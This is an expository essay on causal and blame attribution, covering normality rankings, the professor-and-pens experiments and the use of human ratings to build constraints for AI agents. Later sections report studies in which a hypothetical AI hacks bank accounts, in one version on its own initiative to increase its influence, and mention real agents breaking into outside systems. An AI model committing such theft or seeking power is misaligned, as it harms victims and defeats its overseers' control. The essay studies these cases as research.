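A formula that treats all but-for causes alike is stricter than people are with someone like Peter, who blocks a rescue by accident. That strictness is mostly an advantage in a constraint on removing safeguards. If a developer trained an agent on people's ratings of accidental double preventers, the agent would receive a smaller penalty for disabling a safeguard than for doing the damage directly, even where the harm depended equally on both. It is also unclear whether people would want the lighter penalty here, because the agent disables the safeguard deliberately and the safeguard is routine, like James's daily coffee. People's causal ratings of double preventers rise under those conditions.

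The same strictness becomes a fault when the rule covers omissions. An agent that must never be a but-for cause of harm has to prevent every harm it could prevent. It would have a reason to watch the clerk constantly and to override anyone whose mistake it might have caught. A developer can limit the rule to failures to do what the agent had a duty to do, much as Du and Chen's audit method adds variables only for messages that someone was obliged to send. The duty has to come from outside the equations, because they are the same for the agent assigned to check payments as for any other agent that could have checked them.

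## Norm violations: the professor and the missing pens

Prohibitions, like duties, can distinguish between people whose actions play the same role in the equations. Knobe and Fraser (2008) showed this with a story that Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) use as a test case in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups usually take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails about the rule. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

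Let P be 1 if the professor takes a pen, A be 1 if the assistant takes one, and N be 1 if the receptionist has none when she needs it. Then

N = P ∧ A

Each action is a but-for cause of the problem, with degree of responsibility 1. The degree of blameworthiness does not distinguish the two people either. If each expected the other to take a pen with probability q, then taking one raised the chance of the problem from 0 to q in both cases, and their degrees of blameworthiness could differ only if going without a pen would have burdened one person more than the other.

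Knobe and Fraser asked some participants how much they agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem, and others how much they agreed that the assistant did. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and added a version in which professors are also allowed to take pens. The table gives all the results on the 1 to 7 scale.

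| Version | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Original, professors may not take pens | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Repeat, professors may not take pens | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Repeat, professors may take pens | 3.00 | 3.53 |

The gap in the replication was less than half the original, and its participants were on average neutral about whether the professor caused the problem. But the rule still changed which person was rated higher. The assistant's rating was also a point higher when the professor was allowed to take a pen, although nothing about the assistant had changed. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) tested this effect in four experiments in *Causal superseding*. They propose that when one person violates a norm, people see others as less of a cause.

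### Ranking possible worlds

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations and add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are. A world assigns a value to each variable in the model. The ranking can reflect what usually happens, moral rules, laws, office policies, or how a machine is supposed to work. The equations alone determine what would happen under an intervention. Two worlds may be incomparable, for instance if each is more normal than the other in some respect. Halpern's earlier *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) used a stricter ranking that allows no incomparable worlds.

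Showing that an event was a cause requires finding a world where the event is changed and the outcome doesn't occur. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a witness and require it to be at least as normal as the actual world. If several events qualify as causes, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause, and they expect people to be most willing to name it as the cause.

In the pens case, write each world as (P, A, N). The actual world is (1, 1, 1).

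- The witness for the professor is (0, 1, 0). The assistant takes a pen and the professor obeys the policy, which makes this world more normal than the actual one. The professor's action is a cause.
- The witness for the assistant is (1, 0, 0). The professor still breaks the policy and the assistant, who may take a pen, goes without.

Whether the assistant counts as a cause depends on how normal it is for an assistant to take a pen rather than leave it. If taking one is more normal, the second witness is less normal than the actual world, and the assistant is not a cause at all. If taking and leaving a pen are equally normal, the witness is as normal as the actual world, and the assistant is a cause, though a worse one than the professor. Halpern and Hitchcock commit only to ranking the professor above the assistant. When professors may take pens as well, the two witnesses are about equally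 normal, which fits the closer ratings.

Halpern and Hitchcock added their condition to the original Halpern–Pearl definition, but the modified definition has the same difficulty with the pens and with any two cases that have the same equations. In one of their examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. The modified definition therefore counts the antidote as part of a cause of survival, just as it counts the match as part of a cause of the fire. Most people would accept the match but not the antidote. In the witness for the antidote, the assassin uses poison, which makes the world less normal, and the bodyguard does nothing,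 which makes it more normal. This world and the actual one are therefore incomparable, and the antidote fails Halpern and Hitchcock's condition. They acknowledge that normality is not the only remedy. Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison also gives the right answer.

The ranking can also represent duties. Suppose a neighbour does not water someone's flowers in hot weather, and they die. If the neighbour had promised to water them, a world where the neighbour waters them is at least as normal as the actual one, and the failure is a cause. Without a promise or any other reason to expect help, one can rank that world below the actual one, and the failure is not a cause. Philosophers who hold that omissions are never causes, or always are, can express their views by ranking the same worlds differently.

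A framework that can express all these views makes no prediction until someone chooses the ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this, and they leave psychologists and philosophers to settle which considerations do and should matter. They also argue that people can defend or criticise a ranking on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. But anyone who chooses the ranking after seeing the ratings can fit nearly any result.

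*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) objects to using a single ranking for both what usually happens and what ought to happen. The two conflict in the pens story. Professors usually take pens, so a world where Smith leaves them alone is less normal by frequency but more normal by the policy. The single-ranking account blames the right person only if the ranking gives the policy more weight than the habit. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people often use one kind of norm as a stand-in for the other, working out how someone ought to behave instead of tracking how people usually behave. That may be true, but an auditor still has to decide which kind of norm to use when the two conflict.

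Writing out a ranking could also take a lot of work. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 worlds, which can be strictly ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) shortens the task by assuming that variables normally obey their equations, so the modeller mostly has to list exceptions.

### Scores from imagined alternatives

A ranking puts causes in order but does not measure how far apart they are. Psychologists have proposed models that give each cause a number. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) start from the idea that people who think about an event imagine it happening some of the time and not happening the rest of the time. When they imagine it not happening, they check whether the outcome would have failed to occur, which measures necessity. When they imagine it happening, they check whether it would bring about the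 outcome even if other events varied, which measures sufficiency. With c for how readily people imagine the event happening, between 0 and 1,

score = (1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency

A prohibition lowers c, so people judge a forbidden act mostly by whether it was necessary for the outcome, and a permitted act mostly by whether it was sufficient.

Suppose c is 0.1 for the professor and 0.9 for the assistant. Each action was necessary, so necessity is 1 for both. Each was sufficient only if the other person also took a pen, so the professor's sufficiency is 0.9 and the assistant's is 0.1. The professor scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

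Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, propose that people imagine many variations on what happened and judge how strongly the event and the outcome are correlated across them. These variations tend to be likely in general but also close to the actual case. Their example is a player who wins by drawing a coloured ball from each of two boxes that contain mostly black balls. Two black balls are the likeliest draw, but they are an odd alternative to imagine for a player who has just drawn two coloured ones. A stability parameter s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the actual events get. If s is 0.5, the probability of imagining the professor taking a pen is halfway between 0.1 and 1, or 0.55, and the figure for the assistant is 0.95. With p and a for these two probabilities, the professor's correlation with the problem is

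√( a(1 − p) / (1 − ap) )

and the assistant's is the same with p and a exchanged. The table gives the results, along with those for a different story in which either pen would have been enough to cause the problem. The probabilities are chosen for illustration.

| Situation | Necessity and sufficiency: professor | Assistant | Correlation: professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, professor breaks the rule | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
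| Both needed, both may take pens | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Either enough, professor breaks the rule | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Both models reproduce the main features of the pens ratings. The professor scores higher when the rule is in force, and the assistant's score rises when it is not. The second effect is larger in the illustrative numbers than in the actual ratings, where the assistant's score rose by only one point on a seven-point scale.

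The last row is more surprising because, when either action is enough, the rule-breaker is less of a cause in both models than the person who kept the rule. Overdetermination produced a similar reversal between action and inaction in the story of Ned's boat. If two AI agents each leaked the same customer file and only one had been forbidden to open it, an audit that copied this pattern would perversely give the forbidden agent the lower score.

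The probabilities in these models need not be real frequencies. Quillien and Lucas distinguish how probable an event is from how often people include it when they imagine alternatives. This distinction matters in the pens story because Smith's behaviour was forbidden but quite ordinary. Committee members seemed somewhat more responsible for unexpected votes, but surprise alone would not single out Smith.

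People may have a good reason to select causes this way. Quillien and Lucas hold that doing so finds causes that would lead to the same effect in other situations. Oxygen was necessary for a forest fire, but there is oxygen in many places where nothing burns. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe ask what purpose the concept of actual cause serves, since people could predict and plan without it. Their answer, as Halpern and Hitchcock report it, is that the concept picks out suitable targets for correction. For example, it makes more sense to get professors to buy pens than to stop assistants from taking them.

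According to Quillien and Lucas, the data from earlier studies fit their model but do not distinguish it well from rival models. Their four new experiments favour it. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues set a harder test in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. They taught 47 students that hormone A usually produces hormone B in mice, and that B and C can each produce D. Each student then made 56 judgments. Some were about mice in general, and others were about what would have been different in a particular mouse or why it had or lacked hormone D.

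Rehder and colleagues compared four models: the one Quillien and Lucas use, two new ones in which people draw a limited number of imagined samples, and one that ignored what had happened to the particular mouse. The first model and one of the new ones fitted best, about equally well. Their predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average answers to the questions about why D was present or absent, but only at 0.73 with individual students' answers. Every model missed part of the data. For example, when a mouse had all four hormones, students gave A more credit for D than the two best models predicted. The best-fitting value of s also varied widely, and about a fifth of the students hardly took the actual mouse into account.

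Hormones can't violate norms, so this experiment tests what these models have in common, not how they treat norms. It still gives a reason to be careful with high correlations, because a formula that predicts a group's average judgment may poorly predict what any one member thinks. That matters for a court or a review board, which has only a few members.

### Why a broken rule might matter

Psychologists disagree about what the professor's high rating means. On one account, a broken rule draws people's attention to what would have happened if the person had followed it, and they use that alternative to make a genuine causal judgment. The models above fall under this account.

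Samland and Waldmann argue that people sometimes hear "Who caused this?" as "Who is accountable for this?" In their story, a garden owner named Tom wants both of his gardeners to use only fertiliser A, because mixing two kinds could harm the plants. Alex uses A, Benni uses B, and the plants they share dry up. People were more likely to name Benni than Alex when Benni had broken the rule, and what Benni knew also affected their answers. They did not make the same distinction between the two chemicals, which fits Samland and Waldmann's argument because a chemical cannot be accountable for anything.

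Phillips and Kominsky (2017), in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 439 people. Before asking the causal question, they asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments. People may therefore consider alternatives to Benni's choice without considering alternatives to the fertiliser. If so, the first account also explains the result.

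Their second experiment used a pencil vending machine instead of pens. Professor Smith pulls a red lever and an assistant pulls a black one, and a student who later needs a pencil cannot get one. Among the 258 people in the analysis, those who read that professors may not take pencils tended to pick out the professor, but not his lever, as a cause. Those who read that the red lever had malfunctioned did the reverse. This is hard for Samland and Waldmann to explain, because nobody holds a lever morally accountable. In a third experiment, the story had no broken rule, but Phillips and Kominsky had people think up alternatives to what either the person or the machine did. This shifted causal judgments in the same way. Kominsky and Phillips later published four experiments on the question in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*.

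These results show that a norm can affect causal judgments when morality is not involved. But some people may also hear a moral question when the story is about a person. If many do, the pens ratings are partly evidence about blame, and counting them against a definition of cause would be a mistake.

### Rules that had nothing to do with the harm

On a third account, blame comes first and distorts the causal judgment. In a 1992 experiment by Alicke, people rated a speeding driver as more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Alicke concluded that people who want to blame someone exaggerate what that person caused. Sytsma replied that participants may have assumed the man with the cocaine was a worse driver, which would be relevant to whether he caused the crash. In Sytsma's view, the ordinary concept of cause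 includes responsibility, and people apply it correctly when they give a rule-breaker a higher rating, provided the broken rule is connected to the outcome.

Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, tested that condition in three preregistered experiments with 1,162 participants. In their story, based on a real case, Mark smokes a cigarette at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither of them knows that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. Some participants read nothing about rules. Others read that Mark had broken one of three rules:

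- The festival banned smoking.
- The festival banned going topless, and Mark came in his underwear.
- The festival asked everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record. Mark agreed but did not wear one, and the attempt failed.

In the first experiment, 195 people each read one version. In the second, 287 people saw the version without a rule next to one of the others. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people rated Mark when he broke each rule. A negative number means a lower rating.

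| Broken rule | Causation, one version each | Causation, side by side | Blame, one version each | Blame, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

All the differences in the "one version each" columns were statistically significant, including those for the cap. The powder would have burned just as well if Mark had worn a cap, so considering that alternative gives no reason to rate him as more of a cause. Participants did not think he had known about or wanted the injuries either. When participants could compare the versions, the effects of the dress code and the cap disappeared, and at least 70 per cent gave identical ratings with and without the irrelevant rule. Güver and Kneer conclude that people recognise the effect as a mistake when they have a chance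 to reflect.

The third experiment found the effect even when people judged the accident equally foreseeable. It was designed to test whether the effect arises because a person who ignores rules seems more careless in general, and so more likely to have been able to foresee an accident. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) extended the work to five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants. The first two have the same samples and results as the 2023 experiments, so they are not additional evidence, but a later one repeats the finding with a different story.

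This is the best evidence so far that something people consider irrelevant can affect their blame judgments as well as their causal ones, but it has some weaknesses. The first experiment excluded more than a third of its recruits and had about fifty people per version. In the version with the cap, Mark also went back on an agreement, which may be evidence about his reliability. Showing people two nearly identical stories side by side may also prompt them to be consistent, whatever they thought at first.

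The smoking result suggests the opposite. When people saw both versions, the difference in causal ratings shrank from large to medium, but only about a third gave Mark the same rating with and without the ban. Most people evidently still think a relevant rule matters after comparing the two, and bias alone does not explain that unless the bias survives reflection.

### Which judgments a constraint should copy

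In an article on people as scientists and moralists, Knobe describes two ways of reading such results. People may be trying to reason about causes as a scientist would, with other factors getting in the way, or moral considerations may be part of how they understand causation. For an AI developer, which reading is correct determines whether human judgment is the right target. If the effect of norms is a mistake, a constraint trained on people's ratings will copy it. An agent that caused harm while using the wrong file format would receive a larger penalty than one that caused the same harm while using the right one. If the effect is competent judgment, a formula that has only equations will miss part of what people mean by blame. It would treat an agent that used up a shared computing budget without permission exactly like one that was entitled to its share.

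The festival experiments suggest that people are right about some norms and wrong about others, so a developer needs a way to tell which norms are relevant. One option is to replace the agent's action with one that follows the rule and solve the equations again. Nobody would have been hurt if Mark had not smoked, but wearing a cap would not have prevented the injuries. If the professor had followed the policy, there would have been a pen on the desk.

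This test is not sufficient by itself, because a person can have more than one way to comply with a rule. Güver and Kneer imagine a rule that allows rollerbladers on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt. A skater in a grey shirt who hits a pedestrian could have complied by changing the shirt, which would have made no difference, or by staying off the path, which would have prevented the collision. Ruling out the second option requires knowing the rule's purpose, which the equations do not include.

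A developer who wants to learn from human ratings could also show raters each case both with and without the broken rule. Güver and Kneer's participants gave answers they themselves judged better considered when they saw both versions. Paired cases should filter at least some irrelevant norms out of training data, although nobody in these experiments trained a model on the answers.

If blame depends on cause and cause depends on norms, the definition of blame can also become circular. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that their account avoids this in the pen case because the department's policy specifies who may take pens, so one can tell that the professor broke it without first deciding what caused the problem. A norm such as "don't cause problems" would be circular, because whether the professor violated it depends on whether he caused the problem, which under their definition depends on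 which norms he violated. The rule "do not be to blame for harm" is circular in the same way, so it cannot be one of the norms that determine normality. The developer has to supply other norms, such as permissions and assigned duties, that an agent can check without knowing what it caused.

Even with such a list, an audit can count the same norm twice if it takes its causal scores from human ratings and then adds a penalty for breaking a rule, because the violation has already raised the ratings. It is safer to work out the causes from the equations alone and apply the rules in a separate step, as Du and Chen do when they require a breach of duty before finding an agent culpable. In the pens case, the professor and the assistant would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1, but only the professor would be culpable.

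## An AI system that steals money for its user

The professor and the assistant differed only in what the department's rules allowed them to do. A person and an AI system that cause harm together also differ in kind, and the degree of responsibility takes no account of that difference. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether it matters to people. They asked participants in the UK and the US about Henry Brown, a user, and an AI system that hacks bank accounts after an exchange with him. Break-ins by AI agents are no longer hypothetical. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

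### From request to theft

In the first of five studies, 50 people read that a user named Brown had asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI considered various options, decided on its own to hack hundreds of accounts, and caused millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

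Let U be 1 if the user makes the request, H be 1 if the AI hacks the accounts, and L be 1 if the bank and its customers lose money. The simplest model is a chain:

- H = U (the AI hacks the accounts if the user asks for money).
- L = H (money is lost if the AI hacks the accounts).

Setting either U or H to 0 prevents the loss, so the user and the AI are both but-for causes with degree of responsibility 1. Yet the average blame rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. The causal ratings were also far apart, at 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user.

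This model puts the formula at a disadvantage because it treats the AI as certain to rob a bank when someone asks it for money and certain not to otherwise. Participants' estimates allow a fairer test. On average, they rated the likelihood of the losses at 38.3 without the user and 16.1 without the AI. If we read these ratings as percentages, the loss depended on the user with probability 0.62 and on the AI with probability 0.84. In the remaining cases, something else would have caused the loss. If such a backup halves the degree of responsibility, as Billy's throw did for Suzy, the average degree is 0.81 for the user and 0.92 for the AI. Both calculations correctly rank the AI above the user, but the gap in blame is larger.

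### Who chose the theft

In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In all three, Brown wanted money for a political campaign. The versions differed in what Carro and Lagnado call the AI's agency, meaning how much it chose its own goals and methods.

- Low agency: Brown, now a "malicious user", tells the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at a named bank. The AI finds the security flaws and transfers the funds.
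- Medium agency: Brown asks only for money, as in the first study, and the AI decides to hack the accounts.
- High agency: Brown merely mentions his political plans and his need for funds. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to steal some.

In the table, "dependence" is 100 minus the average rating of how likely the losses would have been without that party.

| AI's agency | Dependence on user | User's blame | Dependence on AI | AI's blame |
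|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76 | 87 | 78 | 47 |
| Medium | 59 | 50 | 81 | 74 |
| High | 52 | 49 | 71 | 73 |

With medium and high agency, participants gave more blame to the party they thought had made more difference. With low agency, their estimates for the two parties did not reliably differ, but they rated blame at 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. This result counts most against the degree of responsibility. A formula whose only input is how far the loss depended on each party cannot produce a 39-point gap from two nearly equal inputs, whether it uses 1/(k + 1), 1/2ᵏ or a probability. The causal ratings differed less, at 82 and 62.2, so a formula that fitted them would still understate the gap in blame.

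Participants here chose the one who gave the order. This also contradicts the preference for whoever acts last, which Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) found when both agents in a chain were human.

Raising the AI's agency from medium to high had no measurable effect on any rating, although the AI then chose its goal as well as its method. The ratings seem to depend on whether the user chose the theft, as in the low-agency version, or the AI did, as in the other two.

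### A formal definition of intention

Choosing to steal is a matter of intention, which degree of responsibility and degree of blameworthiness both leave out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention for an agent that maximises its expected utility. The agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and none had a higher expected utility. To decide whether it also intended an outcome, they ask whether it would still have had a reason to act if that outcome had been settled in advance.

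Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. Let REF(a) be a set of alternatives to compare it with, such as doing nothing. The agent intends to affect the outcome variables O by doing a if O is part of some set of outcome variables O′ that meets two conditions:

- For at least one a′ in REF(a), EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O′ held at the values a would have given it).
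- No smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

The agent intends a particular value of O if it also considered that value possible and expected no other possible value to be better. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a cancer patient therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death.

The larger set O′ handles agents with more than one motive. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death meets the first condition alone. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so he intends both deaths.

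To apply the definition to the bank, let T be 1 if money leaves the customers' accounts and reaches the user. Suppose the user gains 10 units of utility from the money and loses 1 by giving an order. In the low-agency version he expects his order to work, so giving it has a utility of 9, while staying silent has a utility of 0. If T were already fixed at 1, staying silent would have a utility of 10, so he intends the theft. The AI's preferences are unknown, but if it gains 10 from completing the task and loses 1 from the effort, then by the same arithmetic it also intends the theft.

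In the medium-agency version, the user expects the AI to use some lawful method, so he believes that T will be 0 whatever he does. Holding T at 0 would not by itself get him the money, so he would still have a reason to ask. He therefore does not intend the theft, but the AI does. The high-agency version gives the same verdicts.

Whenever only one party intended the theft, people therefore blamed that party most. When both parties intended it, a judgment based on intention alone would blame them equally, but people blamed the user far more.

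Verdicts about intention, like causal verdicts, depend on the choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that an agent diverts onto a loop, where it hits one person and stops before it can reach five others. If "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies" are separate variables, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. The bank case works the same way if a separate variable records that the customers are worse off. Fixing that variable in advance would not bring the thief any money, so the thief intends to take the money but not to make anyone worse off. A developer who forbids an AI agent to intend harm therefore has to control how the agent's model describes the harm.

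### Adding what each party believed

An agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much it believed its action raised the probability of the loss. A user who asks for money might put the chance of a bank robbery at 0.02, while an AI that has decided to commit one might put its chance of success at 0.8. With no costs, these are also their degrees of blameworthiness. That order is right for the medium-agency version, but people blamed the user much more than a degree of 0.02 implies. In the low-agency version, the user and the AI both know about the theft, so both might have a degree of 0.8, and adding this measure to intention does not break the tie between them.

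Participants' ratings of foreseeability do distinguish the user from the AI, and they matched the order of blame in all three versions. In the low-agency version, participants gave the user 81 and the AI 51.9, while in the other two they rated the AI higher. But it is hard to see why the AI in the low-agency version should have foreseen the loss less well than the man who gave the order, since the AI had found the flaws, bypassed the protections and transferred the funds. Participants may doubt that an AI foresees anything, or they may have decided whom to blame first and adjusted their other answers to fit.

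### The same act by a person and by a machine

The third study reversed the roles of the human and the AI, and the money is now for the AI's own political campaign. In one version, read by 78 people, a "rogue AI" tells Brown to make money by infiltrating the bank's accounts, and he does the hacking. In the other, read by 82, the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the accounts. Together, the second and third studies give blame ratings for a human and an AI in each role.

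| What the agent did | Human's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on that order | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Hacked the accounts on its own initiative | 94 | 74 |

In every row the human received between 20 and 40 points more than the AI, but participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the agent did not reliably differ between human and AI in any of the four roles.

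This is hard to account for with any definition that ignores what kind of agent acts. If I is 1 when the instruction is given and E is 1 when the accounts are hacked, the model is E = I and L = E whoever fills each role. A formula that uses only these equations and the facts must assign the same number to an AI executor as to a human one. Definitions of intention and blameworthiness also use beliefs, preferences, available actions and costs, but if those are the same for the AI and the human, the results are the same too.

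One can therefore try different inputs for the AI. To reduce blameworthiness from 87 to 47 in the second row, the cost to the AI of refusing the order would have to be about 45 per cent of N, the number that determines how much a cost reduces blame. The story doesn't specify what the AI would lose by refusing. Alternatively, one could say that an AI under orders has only one available action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow this for a person with a gun to their head, but it would reduce the AI's degree of blameworthiness to 0, far below the rating of 47. That average could combine ratings from people who saw the AI as a mere tool and people who saw it as an agent with a choice. Ratings of the AI in that version did vary more than ratings of the user, with a standard deviation of 33 against 23.

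Carro and Lagnado also favour an explanation based on autonomy. A person can refuse a criminal order, so carrying it out suggests that the person shares the aim, whereas an AI may seem merely to comply. However, Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought each party had. The last row also fits this explanation poorly, because the AI was described as acting autonomously, with no order to hack anything, yet it still received 20 points less than a person would.

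The comparison has weaknesses. Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for the swapped versions separately, so assignment to the two sets was not random. A person robbing a bank because an AI told him to is also a stranger scenario than a person misusing an AI. All participants lived in two rich English-speaking countries, and the weight people give to intention varies between societies.

Still, a gap this large matters to anyone training an AI agent on human blame ratings. The agent would be penalized less for hacking a bank on a user's explicit order than for doing so on its own initiative (47 against 74), yet refusing criminal orders is one of the main things a developer wants it to learn. A constraint based on the degree of blameworthiness would work better here, provided the developer doesn't treat obedience as an excuse.

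### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the low-agency version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking infrastructure and suggest attacks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while it worked. If R stands for the release, the first equation becomes H = U ∧ R. All three parties are but-for causes with degree of responsibility 1.

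| Version and measure | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency, blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Low agency, dependence | 41 | 76 | 71 |
| Medium agency, blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Medium agency, dependence | 43 | 81 | 73 |

In the low-agency version, participants now thought the loss depended far less on the user than on the AI, but they blamed the user far more. The fairer version of the formula gets the order wrong here, whereas before it gave a tie. Perhaps participants reasoned that somebody else would eventually have misused a dangerous system that millions of people could use. If so, the user was replaceable, like the carpenter whose neighbours could have built the ship. Yet his blame was almost the same as in the second study, where dependence on him was 76, so being one of many evidently does not reduce a malicious user's blame.

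The developer's blame ratings are hard to explain by intention. The developer did not intend the theft in either version, but in the medium-agency version people blamed it more than the AI, which did intend the theft. They also blamed the developer about equally for ignoring test results and for failing to run proper tests, although they rated the loss as much less foreseeable in the second case (62 versus 81). A developer that never ran the tests may sincerely have expected no harm. Its degree of blameworthiness is then close to 0 under its actual beliefs and high under the beliefs it would have had after testing. People seem to have judged it by the beliefs it would have had, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend for a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug.

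In the fifth study, 160 people read that the AI had two parts, a large language model that turned the request into steps and an agentic tool that carried them out. This adds one link to the chain and leaves every degree of responsibility at 1. With low agency, average blame was 93 for the user, 48 for the language model and 50 for the tool. With medium agency, the averages were 28, 70 and 79. The tool's higher blame than the language model's with medium agency resembles the result for two humans, where people put more blame on the one who carried out the act.

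The user's rating of 28 is far below the 50 he received for the same request in the second study. The new story left out his political campaign, which may explain part of the drop, but the first study also left it out and he received 45 there. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. If a more detailed description of the software can lower a user's blame this much, an auditor should not base human ratings on reports that describe different systems in different detail. The degree of responsibility is more reliable in this respect.

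### Whether people blame machines more or less

Studies of whether people blame machines more than humans have produced conflicting results, partly because they compare the AI either with the person involved in the same event or with a person who did the same thing in its place. In Carro and Lagnado's medium-agency version, these two comparisons gave opposite results for the same act. The AI received more blame than its user (74 against 50) but less than a human who made the same choice (94).

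On the second comparison, the broadest evidence suggests that people judge machines more leniently than humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 studies that compared artificial partners with human partners who performed equally well. People assigned the artificial partners about half a standard deviation less responsibility. The difference was clear in online studies of imagined interactions but not statistically significant in laboratory studies of real ones. Carro and Lagnado's participants also judged imagined events online, so the gap might be smaller for an AI agent that people had worked with. The combined studies cover credit for good outcomes as well as blame.

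Other experiments find little difference between judgments of humans and machines. In three studies with 628 people, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) described humans and machines that acted autonomously in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and they blamed machines about as much as humans. This fits the idea that people blame a machine less when they think it lacks autonomy, but it is hard to reconcile with the 20-point gap for an AI that acted on its own initiative. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 298 participants judged AI and human therapists, and Carro and Lagnado report that the judgments were relatively similar.

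Driving is the main exception to leniency, though the results differ. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that almost 5,000 people blamed the human more when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes. In a later experiment by Franklin and colleagues, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

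Working with an AI can also increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described two-member teams at a bank that had, for example, rejected loan applicants in a discriminatory way, and left it unclear which member was at fault. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, participants assigned a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human. The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as that person. It was statistically associated with how autonomous participants thought the teammate was, not with how much of a mind they thought it had. The studies were not preregistered, and this analysis cannot prove that perceived autonomy caused the difference, but the studies did measure perceived autonomy, which Carro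 and Lagnado had to infer.

The asymmetry between the roles in the bank story also appears when people judge advisers. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* reports that evaluators in a 2025 experiment held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers when a decision-maker followed their advice. They punished the decision-maker equally in both cases, so a difference in perceived responsibility does not necessarily lead to a difference in punishment.

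In four experiments, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people also assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken over from a machine, even one who had no time to do it (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*). On that basis, Brown's shopping trip should have increased his blame, but it was lower than in the second study, perhaps because participants now had a negligent developer to blame.

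Ratings on separate scales also don't show how people would divide fault among the parties, as courts have to do. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide 100 per cent of the legal fault for accidental harms among the victim, the company that deployed an AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both of their cases, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. How much of a mind they attributed to everyday AI systems hardly predicted whether they did so.

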